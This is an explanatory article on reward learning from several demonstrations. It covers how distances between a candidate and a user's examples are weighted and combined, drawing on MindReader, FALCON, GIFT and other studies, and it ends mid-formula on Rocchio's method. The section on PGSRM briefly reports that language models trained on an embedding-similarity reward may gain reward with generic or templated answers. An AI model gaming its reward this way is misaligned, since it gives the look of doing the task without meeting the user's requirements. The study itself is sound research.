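# Inferring what a user intends from several demonstrations by combining distances

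## What several demonstrations can and cannot tell a reward model

In learning from demonstrations, a person shows a machine learning system what they want instead of describing it. A shopper might upload three pictures of lamps and ask for more like them, a factory worker might guide a robot arm through a task a few times, or a writer might give a language model six old emails and ask for another that sounds the same. The system has to infer from these examples whether the person would accept something new. A common method measures how far a new item is from each example and combines the distances into one score. Nearly any way of combining them works if the examples are similar, but if the examples differ, the right score depends on why they differ, and the examples often don't show why.

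People show examples partly because they can't always find the words for what they want. *AI-Instruments* (2025) describes image-editing tools that take a style from one picture and apply it to another, and one participant liked them because they removed the need to search for accurate words. In *Just Like This* (2026), users of a 3D authoring system speak, point and act out a motion, and a clarification can lead to another demonstration. A method that only combines distances has no clarification step, so it is limited to the examples it is given.

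### Terms and notation

A *demonstration* is an example the user gives of what they want. It can be an item such as a photograph, an end state such as a tidy table, or a sequence of behaviour such as the path of a robot's arm. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from demonstrations, meaning recorded behaviour, from learning from goals, where the user specifies a state to reach. Having several examples causes the same problem in both cases, so "demonstration" covers both here. The $k$ demonstrations are $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and $x$ is a *candidate*, a new item or behaviour that the system has to score against them.

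The *intended concept* is the set of outcomes the user would accept. If the demonstrations are correct, they are a few members of this set. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for questions and answers with an unknown function that assigns 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. The learner receives only some of the answers that score 1. The set of correct answers may be enormous, but the learner only has to produce one of them. In *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024), concepts include spatial relations between objects, driving scenarios and human motions such as jumping jacks.

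A *reward model* is a function $R(x)$ that gives a candidate a number, which a learning system then tries to make high. A *preference model* predicts which of two candidates a person would choose. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(x'))}},$$

so that equal rewards mean a coin toss and a large gap means near certainty. Demonstrations can feed a preference model too. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, count each text a user supplies as preferred to the texts the language model writes by itself, which turns fewer than ten samples into a large stock of comparisons.

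An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an item, so that a program can compare items by distance. The distance between a candidate $x$ and a demonstration $g$, written $d(x, g)$, is usually measured between their embeddings. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives two ways to turn this distance into a reward. The reward can fall steadily with distance, as in $R(x) = -d(x, g)$, or it can be 1 when the distance is within some threshold and 0 otherwise. With $k$ demonstrations there are $k$ distances, and a formula has to combine them into one number.

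A bad formula does more harm in some settings than in others. Image search by example only ranks pictures that already exist, and the user can skip a poor result. A robot that learns from a reward, or a language model fitted to one person's writing, is trained to produce whatever scores highest. If the formula gives a high score to something the user never wanted, training will tend to produce it.

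### Which features matter?

A single demonstration has many features, and it doesn't show which ones the user cares about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug past a laptop to a person. From one demonstrated path, the robot could conclude that it should stay close to the person, keep away from the laptop, do both, or move in curves. The paper describes paths by five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. For each feature, a user may want more of it, want less of it, or not care, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences, excluding the user who cares about none of the features.

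Further demonstrations can rule out more of the preferences a user might hold. Suppose the user never acts against a preference they hold, and every path is clearly high or clearly low on each feature. After one path, the user either wanted the value each feature had or did not care about that feature, so $2^5 - 1 = 31$ of the 242 preferences remain. Suppose a second path matches the first on three features and has the opposite values on the other two. The user cannot care about those two features, so 7 preferences remain. A third path that reverses one more feature leaves 3.

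Only the features that changed between paths helped narrow down what the user intends here. Two features stayed the same in every path. Both may matter, or one may matter while the other matched by luck. Strict elimination can't distinguish these cases, however many matching paths the user adds, but a probabilistic method can treat repeated agreement as evidence against luck. A feature may also stay constant because the setting gave it no chance to vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) mentions obstacles at the edge of the workspace, where demonstrations can hardly show how the robot should treat them.

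What demonstrations reveal also depends on the request. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies household agents that receive an instruction such as "prepare an apple" and must infer from three earlier episodes whether the user washes apples, cuts them, or leaves them on a particular table. Each episode may show several of the user's habits at once. Only the new instruction determines which habit is relevant, so the same three episodes can support different conclusions when the instruction changes.

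Elimination has a softer, probabilistic form. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer a robot's task from one to three demonstrations. Leaving out the starting scene, and writing $C$ for a possible concept, their rule is

$$P(C \mid g_1, \dots, g_k) \propto P(C) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(g_i \mid C).$$

$P(C)$ is the plausibility of the concept before any demonstration, and $P(g_i \mid C)$ is the chance that a user with that concept in mind would produce demonstration $g_i$. A concept that makes one demonstration unlikely becomes less plausible, and a concept that makes it impossible is ruled out. Every factor in the product uses the same $C$, which amounts to assuming that all the demonstrations express one intention. Zandonati and colleagues state this assumption, which is also standard in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward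 functions from behaviour. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) object that it often fails because real datasets mix conflicting behaviour from several sources.

### Four photographs

A user edits four photographs and gives them to a system as examples of the look they like. The photographs differ only in brightness, which the editing program records as 0, 2, 8 and 10, with lower numbers for darker pictures.

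The user may not care about brightness and may simply like the warm colour that all four pictures share. Or they may like both dark and bright pictures but find anything in between dull. They may also have been aiming for a brightness near 5, the mean of the four numbers, and edited carelessly. Three candidates with the same warm colour show how much depends on which explanation is right.

| What the user had in mind | Brightness 1 | Brightness 5 | Brightness 9 |
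|---|---|---|---|
| Any brightness | accept | accept | accept |
| A dark look and a bright look | accept | reject | accept |
| Something near 5 | reject | accept | reject |

Goodness of fit is not enough to choose between readings. The dark-and-bright reading follows the data closely, since 0 and 2 sit together and so do 8 and 10. But a reading with four looks, one for each photograph, fits even more closely and is useless for judging anything new. How strongly the gap in the middle counts against "any brightness" depends on how this user chooses examples, which can't be determined from the four numbers. If the user picked four brightness values uniformly at random between 0 and 10, the two middle values would be at least 6 apart only about 2.6% of the time. But users rarely pick at random, and someone who wants to make it plain that brightness is irrelevant has good reason to show the extremes.

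A fifth photograph would help a little. If its brightness were 5, the dark-and-bright reading would become much less likely, but "any brightness" and "something near 5" would both remain possible. A remark from the user would help much more, as would knowing that two of the pictures came from a nightclub and two from a beach.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour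 can't rule out any reward function.

That much is nearly trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. A person who competently pursues $R$ behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. In the photograph case, the second person hates all four pictures. This part of the argument is less formal, because complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and the result needs a "reasonable" language.

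A mild assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that a user shows only pictures they hate, so the task is not hopeless. But that assumption has to come from outside the demonstrations, and milder cases, such as the careless editor who wanted 5, are much harder to rule out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this difficulty "partial identifiability" and lists the usual remedies: collecting more feedback or making more assumptions. The feedback may not be available, and the assumptions may be too strong.

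### Why one user's demonstrations differ

The photographs illustrate three different reasons for disagreement among demonstrations: harmless variation, mistakes, and several intended concepts.

Harmless variation occurs within a single concept. Joshi and colleagues give the example of solutions to a mathematics olympiad problem, which can differ in approach, wording and punctuation and still all earn full marks. The demonstrator's habits determine which acceptable answers appear. If a question has ten correct answers and each demonstrator chooses with equal probability from a fixed subset of them, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1023$ possible demonstrators, all optimal under the same reward. A system that copies a demonstrator's habits learns something it does not need, and it should instead stop penalising harmless variation.

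A mistake is a demonstration that misses what the user wants, at least in some respect. Merker and colleagues describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and so passes a nearby laptop at varying distances, although they do want the robot to stay clear of it. Their model of the demonstrator makes the ambiguity exact. The probability of a path $\tau$ is

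$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the demonstrations attend to it. Caring and attention enter only as a product. If the distance to the laptop varies freely, the product is near zero, and it is near zero both for a person who does not care and for a person who was not paying attention. More demonstrations of the same kind pin down the product more precisely and leave its two factors as tangled as before. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot ask, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then request new demonstrations.

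The user's mistakes also may not cancel out. Random slips of the hand scatter the edits around the target, so their average comes close to it. But a user whose screen is too bright will make every edit too dark, and the average will be too dark as well. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated errors mislead methods that assume only random noise.

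One person can have several intended concepts. Shaikh and colleagues observe that the email someone prefers depends on the task and on whether the reader is a friend or a stranger. In a dataset of summaries, *EXACT* (2026), a method for personalising text, retrieved the attributes creative, vivid and exclamatory for some of one user's prompts, and humorous, easy and old-fashioned for others. The method chose those labels from ten training prompts, so they are suggestive evidence at best about the user. Still, people write condolences differently from party invitations. Unlike four brightness values alone, the user history in *PrefReward* (2026) offers some clue to which examples belong together, because it stores each past text with the input that prompted it.

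Any rule for combining $d(x, g_1), \dots, d(x, g_k)$ commits its designer to one of these explanations. Averaging the distances suits scattered attempts at a single target, and it rates the photograph at 5 above those at 1 and 9. Counting only the nearest demonstration reverses that order, which suits a user with several looks in mind. If the user does not care about brightness, both rules give the wrong ratings, because brightness should not have been part of the distance.

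## The distance between a candidate and one demonstration

Each item reaches the system as a list of $n$ numbers. They may be features a person can read, such as brightness, or the coordinates of an embedding. (A sequence of behaviour has one such list for every moment, which calls for a matching step as well.) Write $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th number of the candidate $x$ and $g^{(j)}$ for that of the demonstration $g$. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

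$$d_E(x,g)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x^{(j)}-g^{(j)}\big)^2}.$$

Cosine distance compares directions instead,

$$d_{\cos}(x,g)=1-\frac{x^\top g}{\|x\|\,\|g\|},$$

where $x^\top g$ is the sum of the products of matching numbers and $\|x\|$ is the length of the list as a vector. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite ways. Length drops out. A photograph with brightness 2 and warmth 4 would be at distance zero from one with brightness 4 and warmth 8, which makes little sense for features like these. Cosine distance is common for embeddings, which many systems rescale to length 1 anyway. After rescaling, $d_E^2 = 2\,d_{\cos}$, so the two distances rank candidates identically.

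Mahalanobis distance adds a matrix of weights $M$:

$$d_M(x,g)=\sqrt{(x-g)^\top M\,(x-g)}.$$

$M$ is symmetric and positive definite, so any two different items are a positive distance apart. If $M$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the distance is Euclidean. Unequal entries on the diagonal make some features count more than others. Nonzero entries off the diagonal make the effect of a difference in one feature depend on the difference in another.

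Which candidate is nearer can depend on the weights. Suppose one demonstration is a photograph with brightness 2 and warmth 7. Candidate A has brightness 6 and warmth 7, and candidate B has brightness 2 and warmth 4.

| Candidate | Gap in brightness | Gap in warmth | Distance, equal weights | Distance, warmth weighted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

B is nearer under equal weights, and A is nearer once warmth has more than $16/9$ times the weight of brightness. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on the units. If the editing program recorded warmth from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, every gap in warmth would double, which would have the same effect as multiplying warmth's weight by 4.

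### Letting the demonstrations set the weights

Users rarely know what weights they want, but their examples give some indication. If the examples spread widely along a feature, the user apparently accepts any value of it, so it should count for less than a feature on which the examples agree. MARS, an early image-search system, therefore weighted each feature by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the examples on that feature. *MindReader* (Ishikawa, Subramanya and Faloutsos, 1998) says that the designers of MARS gave no reason for choosing this formula over any other that falls as $\sigma$ rises, and derives the weights from an explicit assumption instead.

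MindReader's assumption is that the user has an *ideal point* $q$ in mind, a position in the feature space that stands for what they like best, and that good examples lie close to it under some Mahalanobis distance. The user picks examples $g_1,\dots,g_k$ and can click several times on an especially good one, which gives it a higher score $v_i$. The system then looks for the $q$ and $M$ that minimize

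$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,(g_i-q)^\top M\,(g_i-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \det(M)=1.$$

Without the constraint, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero. The constraint requires a lower weight in one direction to be offset by a higher weight in another. The best $q$ is the weighted average of the examples. The best matrix is $M=(\det C)^{1/n}\,C^{-1}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the examples, which describes how much they vary along each feature and how the features vary together. If $M$ has to be diagonal, the weight of each feature is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Multiplying each gap by $1/\sigma$ before squaring it gives the same weights, so the derivation supports MARS's choice.

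Suppose the four photographs with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10 had warmth 9, 7, 7 and 9. The squared deviations from the average add up to 68 for brightness and 4 for warmth, and the two features don't vary together. Warmth therefore gets 17 times the weight, so a gap of 1 in warmth adds as much to the distance as a gap of about 4 in brightness. But the ideal point still has a brightness of 5, so MindReader would rank the photograph at 5 above those at 1 and 9, though by a smaller margin. This ranking is a compromise between a user who accepts any brightness and one who wanted something near 5, and it can't represent a user who likes two looks, one dark and one bright.

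The full matrix is useful when the relationship between features matters. Ishikawa and colleagues describe a medical researcher who searches for mildly overweight patients, meaning about four pounds per inch of height. The examples lie along a diagonal strip, with short, light patients at one end and tall, heavy ones at the other. Separate weights for height and body weight can't describe this strip, since both features vary a lot. A full matrix can give a low weight to movement along the strip and a high weight to movement across it.

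In a simulated test with two features, MindReader converged on a hidden diagonal distance after five rounds of feedback, while the MARS method never found it. The hidden distance was a Mahalanobis distance, so the test satisfied MindReader's main assumption. In a second test, on a map of Maryland roads, the target was a stretch of the I-270 highway. Given five example points, MindReader's first guess enclosed most of the stretch.

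Five examples can give a useful estimate of $C$ when there are two features, but not when there are many. A full matrix for $n$ features has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 3 for two features and 295,296 for an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size. The formula also requires inverting $C$. Because $k$ examples can vary around their own average in at most $k-1$ directions, $C$ has no inverse with fewer than $n+1$ examples.

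Ishikawa and colleagues handle this case with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variances above zero and leaves the others at zero. Any direction in which the examples agree perfectly therefore gets a weight of zero, which contradicts the principle that agreement should count more. If all four photographs had a warmth of exactly 8, warmth would not affect the distance, and an icy blue picture with a brightness of 5 would match the ideal point perfectly. With five examples in a 768-number embedding, the distance would leave out at least 764 directions, including everything the five have in common.

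A standard fix in statistics is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting it, so that features on which the examples agree get a large but finite weight. The constant controls how much agreement counts, but the examples don't determine its size. With three or four examples and hundreds of features, the examples will agree on many features by chance.

### Learning the weights from choices

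Demonstrations only show what a user likes. A choice between two items also shows something they like less, which makes it more informative about the weights. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, learn the matrix $M$ and the ideal point $u$ together from such choices. They assume that the user always prefers the item closer to $u$, so each choice reveals the sign of

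$$\|x_a-u\|_M^2-\|x_b-u\|_M^2 \;=\; x_a^\top M x_a - x_b^\top M x_b - 2\,(x_a-x_b)^\top M u.$$

The term $u^\top M u$ appears in both squared distances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is linear in the remaining unknowns, $M$ and the product $Mu$. Xu and Davenport first eliminate $u$ by least squares and find an $M$ and a set of distances that match the observed choices as closely as possible. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. They then solve for $u$.

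Doubling every entry of $M$ changes none of the user's choices, so we can recover only the relative weights, however many choices we observe. If the user doesn't care about a feature at all, we also can't recover their ideal value for it, but that value doesn't affect the ranking.

In simulations with 100 items and two, five or ten features, the errors in $M$ and $u$ fell rapidly as the number of choices rose from 10 to 500. With two features, the method ranked items better than two methods that assume Euclidean distance, and only slightly worse when the true distance was Euclidean. With five features, Xu and Davenport also tried refining $M$ and $u$ alternately. This helped little below about 40 choices, where there were too few data, or above about 200, where the first estimate was already accurate. The simulated users never made a mistake, so real users would probably need to make more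 choices.

The method was also applied to admissions data from a PhD programme. For 88 ranked applicants, fewer than 20% of the possible comparisons were enough to identify over 90% of the top 22. Ideal points suit test scores less well than brightness, because they imply that a feature can be too high. From 3,333 comparisons of a larger set of unranked applicants, the method estimated the ideal score on the verbal section of the GRE, an entrance test, at about 158 out of 170, although an admissions committee presumably doesn't prefer 158 to 165.

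Someone who uploads three pictures of lamps won't answer 200 questions about them. Pooling choices from many users means each user answers fewer questions. Manufactured comparisons like those of Shaikh and colleagues require no answers from the user, but they are correct only if the user likes every machine-written draft less than the demonstrations.

### When nearness and intention come apart

There is a more basic objection to scoring by distance than the difficulty of finding the right weights. The objection has four steps.

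1. An embedding puts two items close together when they share what its network learned to register. For images this is largely appearance, and for words it is largely wording and typical context.
2. People often group things by purpose. An intended concept can include items that look nothing alike and exclude items that look almost the same.
3. Only the distances enter a combining rule, and any sensible rule gives a higher score when every distance shrinks.
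4. So if an unacceptable candidate is closer to every demonstration than an acceptable one, every sensible rule ranks the two the wrong way round.

The fourth step follows from the third, so the dispute is over how often such pairs occur. Reweighting is a partial answer, because if an object's purpose corresponds to some direction in the embedding, a suitable $M$ can stretch that direction until the distances are correct. But a few demonstrations don't provide enough data to find such an $M$.

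*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) reports pairs of this kind in a robotics task. A person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot must later decide about objects it has never seen. In both image and text embeddings, a toothbrush and a broomstick were close to the paintbrush, while modelling clay and a tablet with a stylus were far from it.

GIFT replaces the distance with a judgement about intent. The language model GPT-4o takes the demonstrations and examples of behaviour the user did not prefer, and generates the intent that explains the difference between them, such as "pack art supplies". A second call to the model classifies each new object as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. The system treats a relevant object as the matching one from training, so clay is treated as the paintbrush. It treats an irrelevant object as a distractor. The reward function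 learned from the original demonstrations stays the same.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. They compared GIFT with cosine similarity between image embeddings, cosine similarity between text embeddings, and the same language model without the inferred intent. For 250 pairs of robot trajectories per scene, they measured how often each method correctly predicted which trajectory the user would prefer. GIFT outperformed the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The language model did worse without the inferred intent, so the gain can't come only from its general knowledge. The embedding methods still made errors on lookalike objects even when the researchers used the test labels to pick the best similarity threshold.

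These results support the objection for the embeddings tested, although the text embedding, BERT, dates from 2018 and a newer one might narrow the gap. GIFT also shifts some of the difficulty to the language model, which has to choose how broadly to describe the intent. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, but the clay belongs only under the first. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may pick the wrong level of abstraction and that the system has no way to abstain when the intent is uncertain.

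Another robotics experiment looks like even stronger evidence against similarity, but less of it bears on rewards. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways to choose five of 20 available demonstrations for a robot policy to use while it acts. Choosing the five most similar to the current scene, by distance between image embeddings, led to success in 55.7% of 760 simulated episodes. Choosing five at random did about as well, at 55.5%, while choosing the five that had helped most in earlier trial runs raised success to 66.4%.

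Li and colleagues then pooled the demonstrations of two tasks and counted how many of the five nearest came from the right task. When the two tasks had different scenes, all five always did. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, the count fell to 2.50 for one task and 2.40 for the other, about what guessing would give.

The fall to chance is not surprising, because the system compared frames from the demonstrations with the opening image of the new scene, before the robot had moved. If two goals share a scene, that image contains no information about which one the user wants, so no embedding could separate them. Comparing final images, which show whether the wine bottle is on the rack, might well do so. The experiment therefore shows how easily a designer can compare items at a point where they don't differ in the way that matters, not that embeddings fail to capture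 goals. It also used distance to choose examples for a policy, and a distance that is useless for that purpose could still work as a reward.

### Distance to a goal as a guide to action

A distance can correctly identify the finished result and still be a poor guide to progress toward it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied robots that plan by predicting the results of their actions. The planner predicts the states that several five-step action sequences would produce, embeds each state, and favors the sequence containing the state closest to the embedding of a target image. The target is a single correct demonstration of an end state, so there are no distances to combine and no doubt about what the user wants.

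To test the score, Alrasheed and colleagues took moments from successful expert demonstrations and compared the expert's next actions with 100 random action sequences. About 0.5% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was five steps ahead, compared with 5% at ten steps and 33% at twenty. On one task, closing a drawer, the score did worse than chance at twenty steps, with about 75% of the random sequences beating the expert's.

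The embedding and the learned model's predictions might both have contributed to the failures, so the researchers replaced them. They used the simulator to predict outcomes perfectly and measured distance from the true positions of the robot's hand and the objects. Over sixteen tasks, success still fell from 92% with targets five steps ahead to 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. Switching from cosine to squared Euclidean distance in the embedding didn't help with any of the five image encoders they tried, and it made results worse with one.

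Alrasheed and colleagues give two reasons. Progress sometimes requires a detour, as when a gripper has to move away from the target to position itself for a grasp. Also, if the target is far beyond the imagined steps, good and bad sequences end up about equally far from it. The distance fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations, which suggests that the second reason matters more on these tasks.

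Both problems shrink when the planner looks further ahead. When it imagined all twenty steps, no random sequence beat the expert's. In full runs towards an image of the completed task, imagining thirty steps instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% with the same computation. Intermediate targets taken from an expert's run raised it to 76%, but a user who shows only end states doesn't provide these. For such a user, distance is more reliable as a test of finished results than as a step-by-step reward.

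### Text rewarded for similarity

A language model's answer is complete when the system scores it, so problems with progress don't arise. The first objection still applies, that similar items may not be equally acceptable. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained small language models with embedding similarity as the only reward. For each prompt, a stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote a reference answer, which plays the part of a single demonstration. With $e_c$ and $e_p$ as the embeddings of the small model's answer and the reference, the reward was

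$$R=\big(\max(0,\cos(e_p,e_c))\big)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge 1,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ favours answers that are very close to the reference.

The small models were two versions of GPT-2. The five tasks were naming the colour two others make when mixed, giving antonyms, sorting words into categories, copying text exactly, and turning a positive sentence into a negative one. Plashchinsky trained the models for 100,000 episodes per task with the similarity reward and with a reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The 0-or-1 reward stayed near zero throughout, because the models almost never produced a fully correct answer to learn from. The similarity reward rose on every task, to between 0.7 and 0.8 for antonyms and between 0.35 and 0.5 for categories.

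This is good evidence that partial credit gives a model something to learn from, but weak evidence that the models learned the tasks, because the results are curves of average reward and training stability, not the share of correct answers. In the copying task, an exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1 and so earns a reward of 1, but the average reward levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8. That could mean that most answers were perfect copies and the rest were far off, or that every answer was roughly right and none was an exact copy.

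Antonyms are a hard case for any similarity reward. Many word embeddings put opposites close together because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so a model could get much of the reward by repeating the input word instead of giving its opposite. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers may score well without meeting the task's requirements. On the sentiment task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the model's answers became much less varied, which is consistent with the model having found such a template.

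## Combining the distances: average, nearest example and the rules in between

Papadias, Tao and colleagues study a problem similar to combining distances to demonstrations in *Aggregate Nearest Neighbor Queries in Spatial Databases*. Several people want to meet, and they can pick the place that minimizes the total distance everyone travels, the longest journey anyone makes, or the shortest one. The first two make sense for a meeting because everyone has to get there. With demonstrations, a good result doesn't have to be close to all of them. If a user likes both dark and bright pictures, a good dark picture can be far from the bright ones.

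### One formula with an exponent

Wu, Faloutsos and colleagues (2000), in *FALCON*, put all three options on one scale. FALCON is a system for searching images and other data by example. The user marks some items as good, and the system ranks the rest of the database by their distance from the whole set. Its combining rule is a *power mean*, a family of averages with one exponent $a$:

$$D_a(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,g_i)^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

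The system raises each distance to the power $a$, averages the results, and raises that average to the power $1/a$. If $a$ is negative and $x$ is at distance zero from a demonstration, the formula would divide by zero, so Wu and colleagues set the combined distance $D_a(x)$ to 0. The formula is undefined at $a=0$, but as $a$ approaches 0, the combined distance approaches the geometric mean of the distances. A weighted version lets the user count some demonstrations more than others.

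With $a=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average distance, and with $a=2$ the root mean square. A larger exponent gives long distances more influence. A distance of 9 contributes 81 times as much as a distance of 1 when $a=2$, but only 1/81 as much when $a=-2$. As $a$ goes to infinity only the farthest demonstration matters, and as $a$ goes to minus infinity only the nearest one does.

In the example of the four photographs with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10, a candidate with brightness 1 has distances of 1, 1, 7 and 9. A candidate with brightness 5 has distances of 5, 3, 3 and 5. Lower scores are better.

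| Exponent | Rule | Brightness 1 | Brightness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | farthest | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | root mean square | 5.74 | 4.12 |
| 1 | average | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1/2 | | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| −2 | | 1.40 | 3.64 |
| $-\infty$ | nearest | 1 | 3 |

When the exponent is above about 0.67, the rule ranks the picture in the empty middle ahead of a picture that sits between two of the user's own. Below that value, the order is reversed.

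If we score the demonstrations themselves by the root mean square, the photographs at 2 and 8 get 5.10 and those at 0 and 10 get 6.48, so all four score worse than brightness 5, which the user never showed. The average distance has a milder form of this problem. It gives 4 to every brightness from 2 to 8, so it doesn't single out the middle, but it still ranks the photographs at 0 and 10 below it. Ranking the user's own examples below 5 is correct if the user wanted 5 and edited carelessly, but otherwise the method has probably inferred the wrong intention.

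In *Multimedia Queries by Example and Relevance Feedback*, Wu, Faloutsos and colleagues (2001) describe positive exponents as a fuzzy "and" and negative ones as a fuzzy "or". To score well, a candidate must be close to every demonstration under the farthest-distance rule, but only to one under the nearest-distance rule. The rules in between are fuzzy because one long distance worsens a candidate's score without deciding it.

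A negative exponent keeps the score fairly close to the nearest distance. The score is at least the nearest distance and at most $k^{1/|a|}$ times that distance. With four demonstrations and $a=-5$, the factor is 1.32, so two candidates can switch order relative to a nearest-distance ranking only if their nearest distances are within 32% of each other. With $a=-2$ the factor is 2, so the other demonstrations can affect the ranking more. For example, a candidate at distance 1 from one demonstration and very far from the other three scores 2, while a candidate at distance 1 from two of them and very far from the other two scores about 1.41. The nearest-distance rule gives both a score of 1.

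### Where "and" becomes "or"

The exponent of 1/2 in the table is positive, but it still favours the picture at 1, as an "or" should. Wu and colleagues say that positive exponents make concepts with separate parts impossible, but they tested only two positive values, 2 and 5. In *Aggregate Similarity Queries in Relevance Feedback Methods for Content-based Image Retrieval*, Razente, Barioni and colleagues (2008) drew the contours of the same rule for three points in a plane and found that separate regions can appear whenever the exponent is below 1.

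The geometry confirms that $a=1$ is the boundary. For $a\ge 1$ and Euclidean distance, $D_a$ is a convex function. If two candidates score better than some threshold, so does every point on the line between them, so no threshold can accept a dark picture and a bright one but reject the picture halfway between. The same is true of Mahalanobis distance, so changing the weights doesn't remove this limit.

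For $a<1$, the score has a local minimum at every demonstration. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, moving a candidate a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ away from $g_1$ adds $\varepsilon^a$ to the sum. The other terms change by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, which is much smaller than $\varepsilon^a$ when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, so the score gets worse in every direction. For negative exponents, the score at each demonstration is zero. For exponents between 0 and 1, it is above zero, and the minimum can be too shallow to matter, as with exponents from 0.67 to 1 in the photograph example.

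Wu and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an investor looking for stocks whose price traced a V or an upside-down V. The investor thinks of both shapes as one idea, a sharp turn. But a single convex region that includes both shapes also includes everything between them, such as a flat line, and adding more examples of either shape can't exclude the flat line.

### Squared distances and the centroid

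The exponent 2 deserves separate treatment, because with Euclidean distance it reduces all the demonstrations to one point. That point is the *centroid* $\bar g=\frac1k\sum_i g_i$, the average of the demonstrations' embeddings. Split each difference into two parts, $x-g_i=(x-\bar g)+(\bar g-g_i)$, then square and average:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\|x-g_i\|^2=\|x-\bar g\|^2+\frac{2}{k}(x-\bar g)^\top\sum_{i=1}^k(\bar g-g_i)+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\|\bar g-g_i\|^2.$$

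The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term doesn't contain $x$. So

$$D_2(x)^2=\|x-\bar g\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

For the photographs, the centroid is 5 and the constant is 17. Brightness 1 gets $16+17=33$ and brightness 5 gets $0+17=17$. These sums are the squares of the values in the table.

The constant is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. Four photographs with brightnesses of 0, 2, 8 and 10 produce the same ranking as four that all have a brightness of 5. The spread of the demonstrations therefore has no effect, even though it might show how broad the intended concept is.

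Averaging cosine similarities has the same effect. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine distance from $x$ to the demonstrations is $1-x^\top\bar g$, which depends on the demonstrations only through their mean $\bar g$. Scoring a candidate by its average cosine similarity to the user's examples is therefore a centroid method, even if the code never computes a centroid.

Computing the distances separately does have the advantage of working on data that a program can compare in pairs but can't average. Razente and colleagues mention DNA sequences as an example. FALCON uses only pairwise distances, so it works on such data as well.

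### Methods that keep one point

Many methods compute the centroid directly. The oldest well-known one comes from text search. Joseph Rocchio's method of 1971 starts from the user's query $Q$, shows some results, and lets the user mark them as relevant or irrelevant. It then moves the query:

$$Q'=\alpha Q+\beta\,\bar g_{\text{relevant}}-\gamma\,\bar g_{\text{irrelevant}},$$

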